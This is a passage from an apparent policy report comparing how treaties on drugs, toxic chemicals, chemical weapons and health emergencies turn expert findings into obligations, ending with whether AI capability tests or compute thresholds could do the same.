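Reformers argue that governments have politicised the science from the start. IDPC's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* (2020) reports that when the Commission voted on cannabis in 2020, a group of drug policy organisations said the original decisions of the 1950s had been driven by prejudice, with no scientific evaluation. Governments can also pressure the scientists before any vote. A WHO research project concluded in 1995 that traditional coca use appeared to do no harm to health, and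 Jelsma writes that American threats to cut the WHO's funding prevented its publication. In the 2025 review, the United States, France and Peru spoke publicly against removing coca leaf from the schedules, which Jelsma and Walsh believe influenced the committee. The committee's stated reasons resemble those governments' warnings, though members could have reached the same view from the figures on cocaine production.

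Defenders of the vote can answer that a listing records a danger but also commits governments to policing and prosecution, and can take away a farmer's living or a patient's medicine. A committee of pharmacologists and psychiatrists has no mandate to decide how much of this burden a country should bear. When governments reject a recommendation for such reasons, they are doing the job the 1971 convention gives them.

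This is a good argument for having a vote, but it is less convincing as a defence of how governments have voted, because they do not have to explain which costs outweighed the findings. A delegation that disbelieved the WHO about cannabis could vote the same way as one that accepted the evidence but worried about enforcement. Requiring written reasons would at least make the two easier to tell apart.

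The coca review exposed a different weakness. The WHO treated Indigenous rights as outside the committee's mandate, as a strict division between science and policy requires. Governments were then supposed to consider those rights, but they had no vote. The 1971 convention is better in one respect, because it let China bring ketamine before the Commission against the WHO's advice. Bolivia had no such option under the 1961 convention.

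## How do the treaties on toxic and weapons chemicals add substances?

Two UN treaties on toxic chemicals rely on similar expert advice but have different voting rules for adding a chemical. Under the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts chemicals that persist for years in the environment, three quarters of the governments voting can list a chemical if consensus fails. The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, requires consensus, and a few governments have used that rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off its list since 2006. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a proposal to add a chemical passes unless at least one government objects, in which case it goes to a vote.

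### What a listing does

Most states belong to both treaties on toxic chemicals. The Stockholm Convention has 186 parties and the Rotterdam Convention has 167, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), and their conferences have met jointly since 2013. Governments nominate the 31 experts on each treaty's review committee.

A Stockholm listing has much heavier consequences than a Rotterdam listing. Parties to Stockholm must stop making and using a chemical listed in the treaty's Annex A, apart from any exemptions. A Rotterdam listing only starts a procedure called prior informed consent. Each government states whether it will accept imports of the chemical, and exporting governments must make sure their companies respect that decision. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the procedure does not itself ban or restrict any chemical.

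| | Stockholm | Rotterdam | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a proposal | Expert committee | Expert committee | Head of the secretariat |
| If governments cannot agree | Three quarters of those voting can list | No listing | Two thirds of those voting can list |
| Whom a listing binds | States that do not stay outside | Every party | Every party |
| When it takes effect | A year after the UN's notice | On a date in the decision | Normally 180 days after notice |

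The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) gives states two ways to opt out of a new listing. A party has a year to notify the UN that it cannot accept the listing. A state can also declare, when it joins, that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. India did this in 2006, according to the regulatory news service Enviliance. The Rotterdam Convention has no such opt-outs. In May 2025, for example, governments listed the pesticide carbosulfan under that convention, with effect for all parties that October.

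### How endosulfan got through the expert committee

Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers once used widely on crops such as cotton and tea. The European Union proposed it for the Stockholm list in 2007, and India, the largest exporter, opposed the proposal. The review committee works in three stages:

1. Screening. The members check whether the chemical persists in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from where people use it and causes harm.
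2. Risk profile. They judge whether the chemical, because it travels, is likely to do enough damage to people or nature to justify global action.
3. Risk management evaluation. They look at possible controls, including what these would cost and what could replace the chemical, and then decide what to recommend to governments.

The committee had settled every earlier decision by consensus. For endosulfan it voted at each stage:

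| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Does endosulfan meet the screening criteria? | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| October 2009 | Does the risk justify global action? | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| October 2010 | Should governments ban it, with exemptions? | 24 | 0 | 5 |

At the first meeting, a Spanish scientist presented evidence that endosulfan had a half-life of more than six months in soil and had turned up in the Arctic. India's member objected that there was too little evidence from the tropics and that some of the evidence presented came from laboratories instead of the field. Japan's member thought endosulfan might not count as persistent under certain conditions, and Sierra Leone's member also questioned the laboratory data. The chair replied that the criteria did not require field data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17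 October 2008* (2008).

The chair suggested waiting a year, but Sweden's member called for a vote and most of the others agreed. India argued that the rules required consensus. The UN's legal adviser answered that the treaty lets the committee decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if efforts at consensus fail. China and India then refused to take part in the vote.

India, which wanted every decision to be unanimous, took its complaint to the governments' conference in 2009, but the conference did not act on it. IISD's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC* (2009) records that the legal adviser told the next committee meeting that a different reading of the treaty would itself need consensus among governments. India could not get that consensus, so its complaint failed.

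In 2009, India's member walked out of the group drafting the risk profile. The remaining members wrote up India's conclusion as an alternative text, so that the full committee could choose between the two texts. The chair again suggested a year's delay, and the committee again voted. In its decision, the committee conceded that the evidence of harm to human health was "not fully conclusive". It could still proceed because, under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal.

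Without the votes, endosulfan would probably have reached governments at least two years later. The committee members' independence is harder to judge. In 2010 the legal adviser said that they answered to the conference, not to their own governments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010). But two years earlier, India's member told the committee that he represented his country's environment ministry.

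The committee does not always use its power to vote. In 2013 India's member held up another pesticide, dicofol, at the screening stage, according to AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (2013). Governments did not list it until 2019. Voting also helps less when the members are more evenly divided. In 2009 they split 12 to 9, with eight abstaining, over how to proceed with short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. They postponed the question, and governments listed the chemicals in 2017, after ten years of review.

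The committee cannot block a proposal on its own either. If it sets a proposal aside at the screening stage, the government that proposed it can resubmit it. If the committee rejects it again, that government can ask the conference to let the proposal proceed. The 1961 drug convention has no such procedure.

### What did governments do with the recommendation?

Governments listed endosulfan in April 2011 without a vote, although Switzerland had pointed out at the meeting that they could hold one. India supported the decision on the last day, noting that it would have six years to phase the chemical out and could seek five more, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011).

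The Hindu reported that the listing allowed farmers to keep using endosulfan against specified pests on specified crops, including tea, rice, wheat and mangoes. A campaigner at the Pesticide Action Network called these exemptions a necessary compromise to win India's agreement. The committee had also recommended exemptions, so they were not simply a political concession.

In 2015 governments listed a chemical by vote for the first time, adding the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's opposition. This shows that a vote was a real possibility, which makes it more likely that the voting rule also influenced the endosulfan talks, as it probably did the ozone talks of 2007.

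Listing a chemical does not automatically bind every state. The endosulfan ban took effect for most parties in October 2012 but for Canada only in August 2022, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). India's cabinet approved seven listings in 2020, but not endosulfan's. By then the treaty mattered less for Indian farmers because the country's Supreme Court had halted endosulfan production and use in May 2011.

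Exemptions have since become a bigger problem. In 2025 governments listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in plastics, sealants and many other products, but allowed some uses until 2041. The expert committee had not thought many of the requested exemptions necessary, and one delegate complained that the requests had bypassed its review. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Stockholm conference prides itself on never having overturned a recommendation from its experts. That record is less impressive if governments accept a recommendation and then exempt many of the chemical's uses.

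Some late exemptions are easier to justify. The airline industry had assured the committee that it was replacing UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. After governments banned it in 2023, it turned up in tapes and adhesives, a problem that affected nearly 4,000 aircraft on order for more than 60 countries. Several states had opted out of the listing because of this. In 2025 governments reopened a listing for the first time and allowed the aircraft uses until the end of 2030. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams of UV-328, but delegates worried that other industries would learn to ignore the committee and ask for exemptions later.

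### Why is chrysotile asbestos still not on the Rotterdam list?

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the main form of asbestos still in use, mostly in cement pipes and roofing. According to the WHO, it causes mesothelioma, cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, and the lung disease asbestosis. Rotterdam's committee recommended listing it, and in October 2006 governments agreed that it met the treaty's criteria. But several, including Canada, India and Russia, opposed listing it.

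The countries opposing the listing of chrysotile have changed over the years. In June 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam spoke against it, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. India had dropped its objection by then, and Canada dropped its own in 2012. In 2017 the opponents were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, Syria and India, which had changed its mind again, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Because one objection is enough to block a listing, persuading Canada, a leading opponent, did not change the result.

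Opponents have argued that workers can handle chrysotile safely under proper controls and that a listing would damage a legitimate trade, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $600 million a year in 2005. The safe-use argument would be a reason not to ban chrysotile, but Rotterdam does not ban anything, so a government that believed in controlled use could tell the others that it would keep accepting imports.

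So the weight of the legal obligation cannot explain the deadlock, though a listing may still hurt exporters. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and Argentina and others say private certification schemes then refuse produce grown with them. Observers at the 2025 meeting disputed this, because the main schemes had already classed the chemicals under discussion as hazardous. A producer of asbestos still has an interest in keeping its product off an official list of hazardous chemicals.

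Six governments opposed listing chrysotile at the latest conference, in May 2025. Under a three-quarters voting rule like Stockholm's, 18 votes in favour, out of 24 cast, would have been enough to list it.

### Attempts to end the veto

In 2017, governments considered letting a 75% majority list a chemical. Supporters of the asbestos trade blocked that change as well, according to the campaigning magazine Hazards.

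A 2023 proposal would have bypassed the veto by creating a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The informed consent procedure would have applied to them among the countries that ratified the change. The amendment needed three quarters of the votes and fell just short. Opponents had less reason to fear this version because they could have stayed out of it, but enough of them still voted against it.

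In 2025 Kazakhstan, a chrysotile producer, proposed that the conference drop any item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings. That could have removed chrysotile from the agenda for good, but Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness and a review of how the experts work, because it thought they were recommending chemicals based on poor national decisions. The European Union rejected the idea of another committee. Governments agreed on measures such as online training for the experts and translations of their handbook. None of these measures affects the veto, so chrysotile goes back on the agenda in 2027.

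### How much does the voting rule explain?

The clearest comparison comes from the joint meetings in Geneva in 2025. On 4 May the Stockholm conference agreed to ban chlorpyrifos, a widely used pesticide, with exemptions. Four days later the Rotterdam conference failed to list it, which would have meant telling importers about it, because Russia objected that it did not meet the criteria. Over the whole session, Stockholm listed all three chemicals its experts had recommended, while Rotterdam listed two of ten.

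Endosulfan also went through both treaties, with a shorter delay at Rotterdam. Governments first considered it there in 2008, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Endosulfan*. Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009) reported that 28 of the 29 members at a March 2009 meeting of the Rotterdam committee supported listing and only India's member opposed it. India dropped its objection in June 2011, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *India's Consent takes Endosulfan on the PIC List*. By then India had little reason to keep objecting, since the Stockholm listing had come two months earlier and the Supreme Court's order a month earlier.

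These cases suggest that the consensus rule does a lot of damage, but the treaties differ in other ways that also make Stockholm's decisions easier:

- Governments that dislike a Stockholm listing can stay outside it, so they have less reason to fight. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the opt-out.
- Stockholm's members can trade exemptions for support. A Rotterdam listing has no exemptions to trade.
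- Poorer countries can get money to carry out Stockholm's rules. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, had set aside $413 million for this in its latest funding period. Rotterdam has no such fund.
- Many of the chemicals that Stockholm first covered were already going out of use. Rotterdam often deals with products that companies still sell in large amounts, and producer countries are behind almost all of the current objections.

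The committees also do different jobs. Stockholm's experts assess the danger of a chemical themselves, while Rotterdam's mainly check whether countries in at least two regions have restricted it for reasons that meet the treaty's criteria. A government can therefore challenge a Rotterdam recommendation by criticizing another country's regulators. That may explain some of the disputes over pesticides, but it cannot explain the dispute over chrysotile, because governments accepted long ago that chrysotile met the criteria.

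### How the Novichok agents joined the chemical weapons lists

Rotterdam's defenders can say that a listing with no opt-out ought to need everyone's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention does without that requirement. Its listings bind all 193 parties with no opt-out, yet no single government can block one. Article XV sets out a simplified procedure for changes to its lists of chemicals:

1. A government sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the treaty.
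2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would mean for the treaty and how states apply it.
3. The Executive Council, which consists of 41 governments, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. All parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
5. If anyone objects, the Conference of all parties decides at its next session. It needs two thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus.
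6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless governments choose another period.

Governments first used this procedure to add chemicals after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The treaty already prohibited the attack because it bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Novichoks were not on its schedules, so states did not have to declare them or allow routine inspections of facilities that made them.

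In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the strictest list. Russia responded in November with its own proposal, which covered five groups of chemicals, including some nerve agents that are not Novichoks. In January 2019, the Executive Council recommended the first proposal but not Russia's. Russia objected within the 90 days, which sent the matter to the Conference.

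Russia dropped one of its five groups before the Conference met in November 2019. Governments adopted both proposals by consensus, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020. As with endosulfan, governments struck a bargain even though a vote was possible. Each side got most of the chemicals it wanted listed, and Russia accepted the listing of agents that other governments accused it of using.

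Russia's objection delayed the change but did not stop it. If nobody had objected, the three periods of 90, 90 and 180 days would have totaled just under a year. The process instead took almost 20 months, largely because the Conference did not meet until November. A special session could have shortened the wait.

Scientists had no formal power at any point. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which has 25 independent experts, advises the Director-General, and Article XV does not mention it. In 2018, after the attack, the Director-General asked the board for advice on new nerve agents. Before the treaty's 2013 review conference, the board had reported that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Governments with secret weapons research knew more than the board and had reasons not to share what they knew. Experts under an AI treaty could be similarly uninformed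 if developers did not have to show them their most capable models.

Most of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals, so a small change to a molecule does not necessarily put it outside the list. Governments accepted these broad entries more easily because almost nobody makes money from Novichoks and no industry had to give up a product. Schedule 1 also still allows small amounts for research and protection. Governments have not yet tried to use the procedure to add a chemical that an influential member sells in large quantities, as they have with asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention.

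## What follows when the WHO declares a health emergency?

When the Director-General of the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency, governments receive advice that they can ignore. Neither governments nor the expert committee that advises on the declaration can veto it. Under the drug treaties, by contrast, governments vote on whether a finding takes effect but must then apply the controls. States probably let one official decide that a health emergency exists because the decision binds them to so little. The worst disputes have come when money depended on the declaration.

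### One official decides

The rules are in the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the old version was obsolete. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess it and, if it may be an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours.

To be declared a "public health emergency of international concern", as the WHO formally calls it, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold, so much depends on who applies them.

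When deciding whether there is an emergency, the Director-General must consider the affected state's information, the scientific evidence, the advice of an Emergency Committee and the risks to health and to international traffic. If the Director-General and the affected state cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee gives its view and the Director-General decides. The affected state may put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one whom the affected state has nominated.

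After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A government may go further than the WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work as well. If it holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must normally give its reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot force it to.

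Most of the duties that follow from a declaration fall on the WHO itself. Since 2025, for example, it has had to help states obtain vaccines and other products. It can also pass on information that a government gave it in confidence. Governments often disregard its advice. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended. On 30 January 2020 it advised against restricting travel or trade over COVID-19, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

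### When has the WHO declared an emergency?

The WHO has declared emergencies over influenza, polio (in 2014), Ebola, Zika (in 2016), COVID-19 and mpox. Critics have accused it of delay more often than of overreaction.

| Emergency | Declared | Evidence at the time | Committee's view | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | About two dozen confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States | In favour | Overreaction |
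| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths | In favour | Delay |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases, one of them in a large city on the Rwandan border | In favour, after three meetings against | Delay |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries | In favour, after a split a week earlier | Delay |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Over 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, five deaths | Nine against, six in favour | Delay in June, overreaction in July |
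| Mpox, central Africa | 14 August 2024 | Over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in Congo that year | In favour | Slow arrival of vaccines |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Ten confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths | In favour, two days after the declaration | Late detection |

The WHO knew of the Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Officials had worried about antagonising the affected governments and damaging their economies. Criticism of the 2009 declaration had probably also made them cautious.

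The second Ebola case is harder to excuse as a slow start, because the committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 and advised against a declaration each time. The virus had crossed into Uganda by the June meeting. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially much to lose, since neighbours might close their borders. This was a judgement about how governments would react, whereas the committee's task was to say whether there was an emergency. The Regulations leave some room for such a judgement, as they list interference with traffic among the risks to consider. But the committee could have recognised the emergency and recommended against closing borders, as it did in July. There was also something to gain from a declaration, since the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response a week after it was made.

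For COVID-19 the delay was only about a week. The committee split almost evenly on 22 and 23 January 2020, then agreed on the 30th that the outbreak was an emergency. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also described February 2020 as a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen. That wait probably did more harm than the committee's delay. Governments paid more attention on 11 March, when the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time.

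In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, becoming the first Director-General to do so against the majority of his committee. Opponents pointed out that few people had died, and some members feared that a declaration would increase stigma against men who have sex with men, who accounted for most cases. Cases fell from August, as vaccination began and people changed their behaviour, but how much the declaration contributed is unclear. No independent review on the scale of those after Ebola and COVID-19 has settled whether Tedros or the majority was right.

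### The fastest declaration

In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before convening a committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). Congo had announced an outbreak of Ebola disease two days earlier. Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and because they agreed, the Regulations required him to seek the committee's views only on what to recommend.

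WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the evidence under each of the three conditions. Much of it pointed to an outbreak far larger than the ten confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, two apparently unconnected patients had turned up in Kampala within 24 hours of each other, and health workers were dying. No vaccine or treatment had been approved for this species of the virus. WHO also acknowledged that the true numbers were uncertain. A rule requiring a set number of confirmed cases would have led to a later response.

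The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 people had caught the disease by August, making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, and that Tedros admitted the response was "still playing catch-up". WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still missing many infections.

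The virus had been spreading unnoticed before May, in a region with heavy fighting and a mobile mining population. The epidemic might have been worse still if Tedros had waited, but the two days between the announcement and the declaration were a small part of the time responders lost. A trigger in an AI treaty would have the same weakness if nobody was looking for the capability.

### Why did critics object to a yes-or-no declaration?

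Until 2025, the Regulations let the Director-General either declare an emergency or not, with no option in between. A Director-General who was worried but unsure had to issue the highest alert or appear to be saying that nothing was seriously wrong. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level of alert in 2015. The Emergency Committee asked the WHO for a more nuanced system in January 2020, when it could not agree whether COVID-19 was an emergency. A 2021 review of the Regulations suggested a lower-level "World Alert and Response Notice".

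Governments did the reverse. When they amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" and added a tier above the existing one, the "pandemic emergency". It covers communicable diseases only, and four things must all be true:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
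- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It needs rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The higher tier gives governments a separate label for the worst events, and they can attach stronger duties to it. But it doesn't help an official who hesitates to make the first declaration, the stage at which most of the WHO's delays happened. An intermediate alert might not have solved that either, because worried neighbouring countries could close their borders in response to it too. The WHO had also tried a graded scale for influenza, and it caused a scandal.

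### The vaccine contracts of 2009

In 2009 the WHO had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza, separate from the emergency declaration. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in at least two of the WHO's regions. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced Phase 6 on 11 June after consulting the Emergency Committee. By then there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. The criteria for Phase 6 did not include severity, and the disease was mild for most people who caught it.

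Some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. A draft resolution for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly said the declaration had automatically activated these "sleeping contracts", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010). France had ordered 94 million doses. It managed to cancel 50 million but still had tens of millions left over.

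A year after the announcement, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation in the medical journal BMJ, found that key scientists who had advised the WHO on pandemic planning had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance. The WHO had never disclosed this publicly, and it was also keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. Cohen and Carter asked whether supporters of the companies had sat on the committee and pressed for a declaration.

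There was much better evidence that payments had gone undisclosed than that they had affected the declaration. The United States, Britain, France and Canada had all ordered large amounts of vaccine well before phase 6 was declared on 11 June, so the declaration cannot explain the largest orders. The BMJ's authors conceded the timing when challenged, according to CIDRAP's *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*. Not every government felt bound to buy vaccine either, and the BMJ's own editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), pointed out that Poland declined to.

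Critics also suspected the WHO of making a pandemic easier to declare, but the change in its guidance did not do so. The 2005 guidance had a footnote that listed severity of illness among the factors in assessing pandemic risk, and the 2009 version dropped it, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (2010). The footnote explained the difference between phases 3, 4 and 5 and set no condition for Phase 6, the pandemic phase.

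*Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010) reported that Chan told the committee reviewing the WHO's response that she had never seen evidence of commercial influence on the organization's decisions. The committee, led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, had full access to internal documents and found no evidence of malfeasance, according to its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011). It attributed the decisions to public health officials' ordinary instinct to err on the side of safety when the harm could be serious.

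The review did criticise the WHO for failing to disclose advisers' interests promptly, keeping the committee's membership secret, using needlessly complex phases and lacking a consistent measure of severity. The review was not fully independent, because Chan had proposed it and the Director-General appoints the members of such committees under the Regulations. But it took testimony in sessions open to the press, and nobody has since produced direct evidence that companies influenced the declaration.

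The WHO had defended the secrecy as a way to protect members from outside pressure, according to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*. In practice it left the committee unable to answer the accusation. The WHO published the names and declared interests when the pandemic ended in August 2010, and the Regulations now require the Director-General to tell states who sat on the committee. (Other expert bodies have tried stronger remedies for conflicts of interest.)

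Governments had used phase 6, which described how far a virus had spread, to decide how much vaccine they needed, although that also depends on severity. Better disclosure would not have fixed this problem with the contracts. If experts published findings about AI capability under a treaty, insurers or export-control agencies could likewise use them for purposes the experts had never considered.

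### A fund that waited for people to die

The World Bank tried to avoid such arguments by tying payouts to numbers instead of anyone's judgement. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began in 2017, had $425 million of cover from bonds and similar contracts. Investors received generous interest but lost some or all of their money if an outbreak in poor countries met the contracts' conditions.

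The insurance would pay out for Ebola only if at least 250 people died, including at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic in eastern Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but only a handful died in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate fund of donor money, with looser rules, paid about $61 million.

The insurance paid out for COVID-19, but late. Its conditions required that twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began and that cases were still growing. On 17 April 2020, eleven weeks after the WHO's declaration, an outside modelling firm confirmed that the outbreak had met these conditions. The facility then allocated $195.8 million among 64 of the world's poorest countries, an average of about $3 million each.

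Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued in 2019 that the design was bound to fail, because money helps most when an outbreak is small and the conditions ruled out paying then. The terms were strict because investors could price the risk only if the rules were exact, and because requiring deaths in two countries made investors less likely to pay for a local outbreak. The World Bank nevertheless dropped its plans for a second round of bonds and closed the facility in 2021.

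Numerical triggers can work better than this. The fisheries formulas use surveys that show a decline while there is still time to reduce the catch. The World Bank's fund was meant to act early, but the Bank counted deaths. Those numbers were objective and easy to verify, but deaths come after the chance to contain an outbreak has mostly gone.

### Who rejected the 2024 amendments?

Changes to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time, a form of tacit acceptance. Governments adopted the 2024 amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The WHO formally notified governments that September, and they had until 19 July 2025 to object. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, fifteen and a half months after adoption, which is quick for a change that covers nearly the whole world.

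Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven did so because their constitutions required parliament to approve new obligations first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once it has. In 2022, governments had cut the time for objections from 18 months to ten so that changes would take effect sooner, which left several parliaments too little time to approve them. Britain finished its review in time and accepted all the amendments, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament.

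The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mainly on political grounds, above all sovereignty. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). This reversed its position under President Biden, when it began the process in January 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments. The older text still applies to the states that rejected the changes, as New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations* notes. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, those states would face a level of alert they have never accepted. Tedros has so far avoided this problem by deciding that the 2026 Ebola epidemic is not a pandemic emergency.

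The United States has since left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American contributions. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the WHO lost its largest donor. The United States left even though it could reject amendments to the Regulations, which gave the WHO no power to force a government to do anything.

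### The Pandemic Agreement would attach vaccines to the finding

The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, would give the Director-General's decision more weight. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, explains that, unlike the Regulations, the agreement binds only states that ratify it. It relies on the Regulations' procedure for declaring an emergency and has none of its own.

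Under the agreement, vaccine and drug makers that join a new sharing system would sign binding contracts with the WHO. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, these companies would have to offer the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production against the disease. They would donate at least 10% of production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. In return, they would get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens.

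This would be a real trigger, because one official's finding would oblige companies to hand over scarce products. Companies and governments would both have a strong interest in what the Director-General decides, as they did in the 2009 dispute. The contracts would at least depend on a definition that includes pressure on health systems and social disruption, which the definition of Phase 6 did not.

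The system does not exist yet because governments still have to agree on an annex that sets out how it works. The agreement cannot open for signature until they do. They missed their first target, the Assembly of May 2026, and now aim for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September 2026 they were still debating which pathogens to cover. The draft included any that could spread from person to person and cause a "pandemic emergency" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Once the annex is ready, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025.

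## Can AI capabilities be measured well enough to trigger obligations?

Today's tests of AI are good enough to justify temporary precautions but not to certify that a model is safe. A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and experts must then judge what someone could do with it outside the test. Developers hold most of the evidence. Even with better data, scientists could not decide on their own how sure to be before an obligation starts, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

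### What would the experts have to establish?

To trigger an obligation, a technical body would have to show that an AI system can do something dangerous, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would also have to state how confident it was in the finding and whether the data came from its own tests or from the developer.

Ozone scientists have an easier job on all these points. A CFC molecule is the same everywhere, laboratories can calibrate their instruments against a common standard, and anyone with a monitoring station can sample the air. Countries can measure the amount of unexplained HFC-23 even while they dispute its source.

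Fisheries scientists face a problem closer to that of AI evaluators, because they cannot count every fish. New data can also change their estimates considerably, as happened with western Atlantic bluefin. But they are estimating a quantity in tonnes, whereas AI capability has no natural unit. Fish surveys also become more useful the longer scientists repeat them, while an AI test becomes less useful as models get better at it.

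A system's capabilities also depend on its surroundings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that advises governments, concluded that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. A model that cannot break into a company's network on its own might do so with better software tools. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore holds only for the set-up the evaluators tested.

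### Should the threshold measure compute or capability?

A compute threshold avoids much of this difficulty, and inspectors can check the compute that developers report against the chips those developers own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites researchers who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it requires hardware from a concentrated supply chain. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, but this pattern, which researchers call a scaling law, is only an empirical observation and may not continue.

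There is little agreement on how much computation makes an AI system dangerous. The same review lists treaty proposals with thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's presumption also differs from the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

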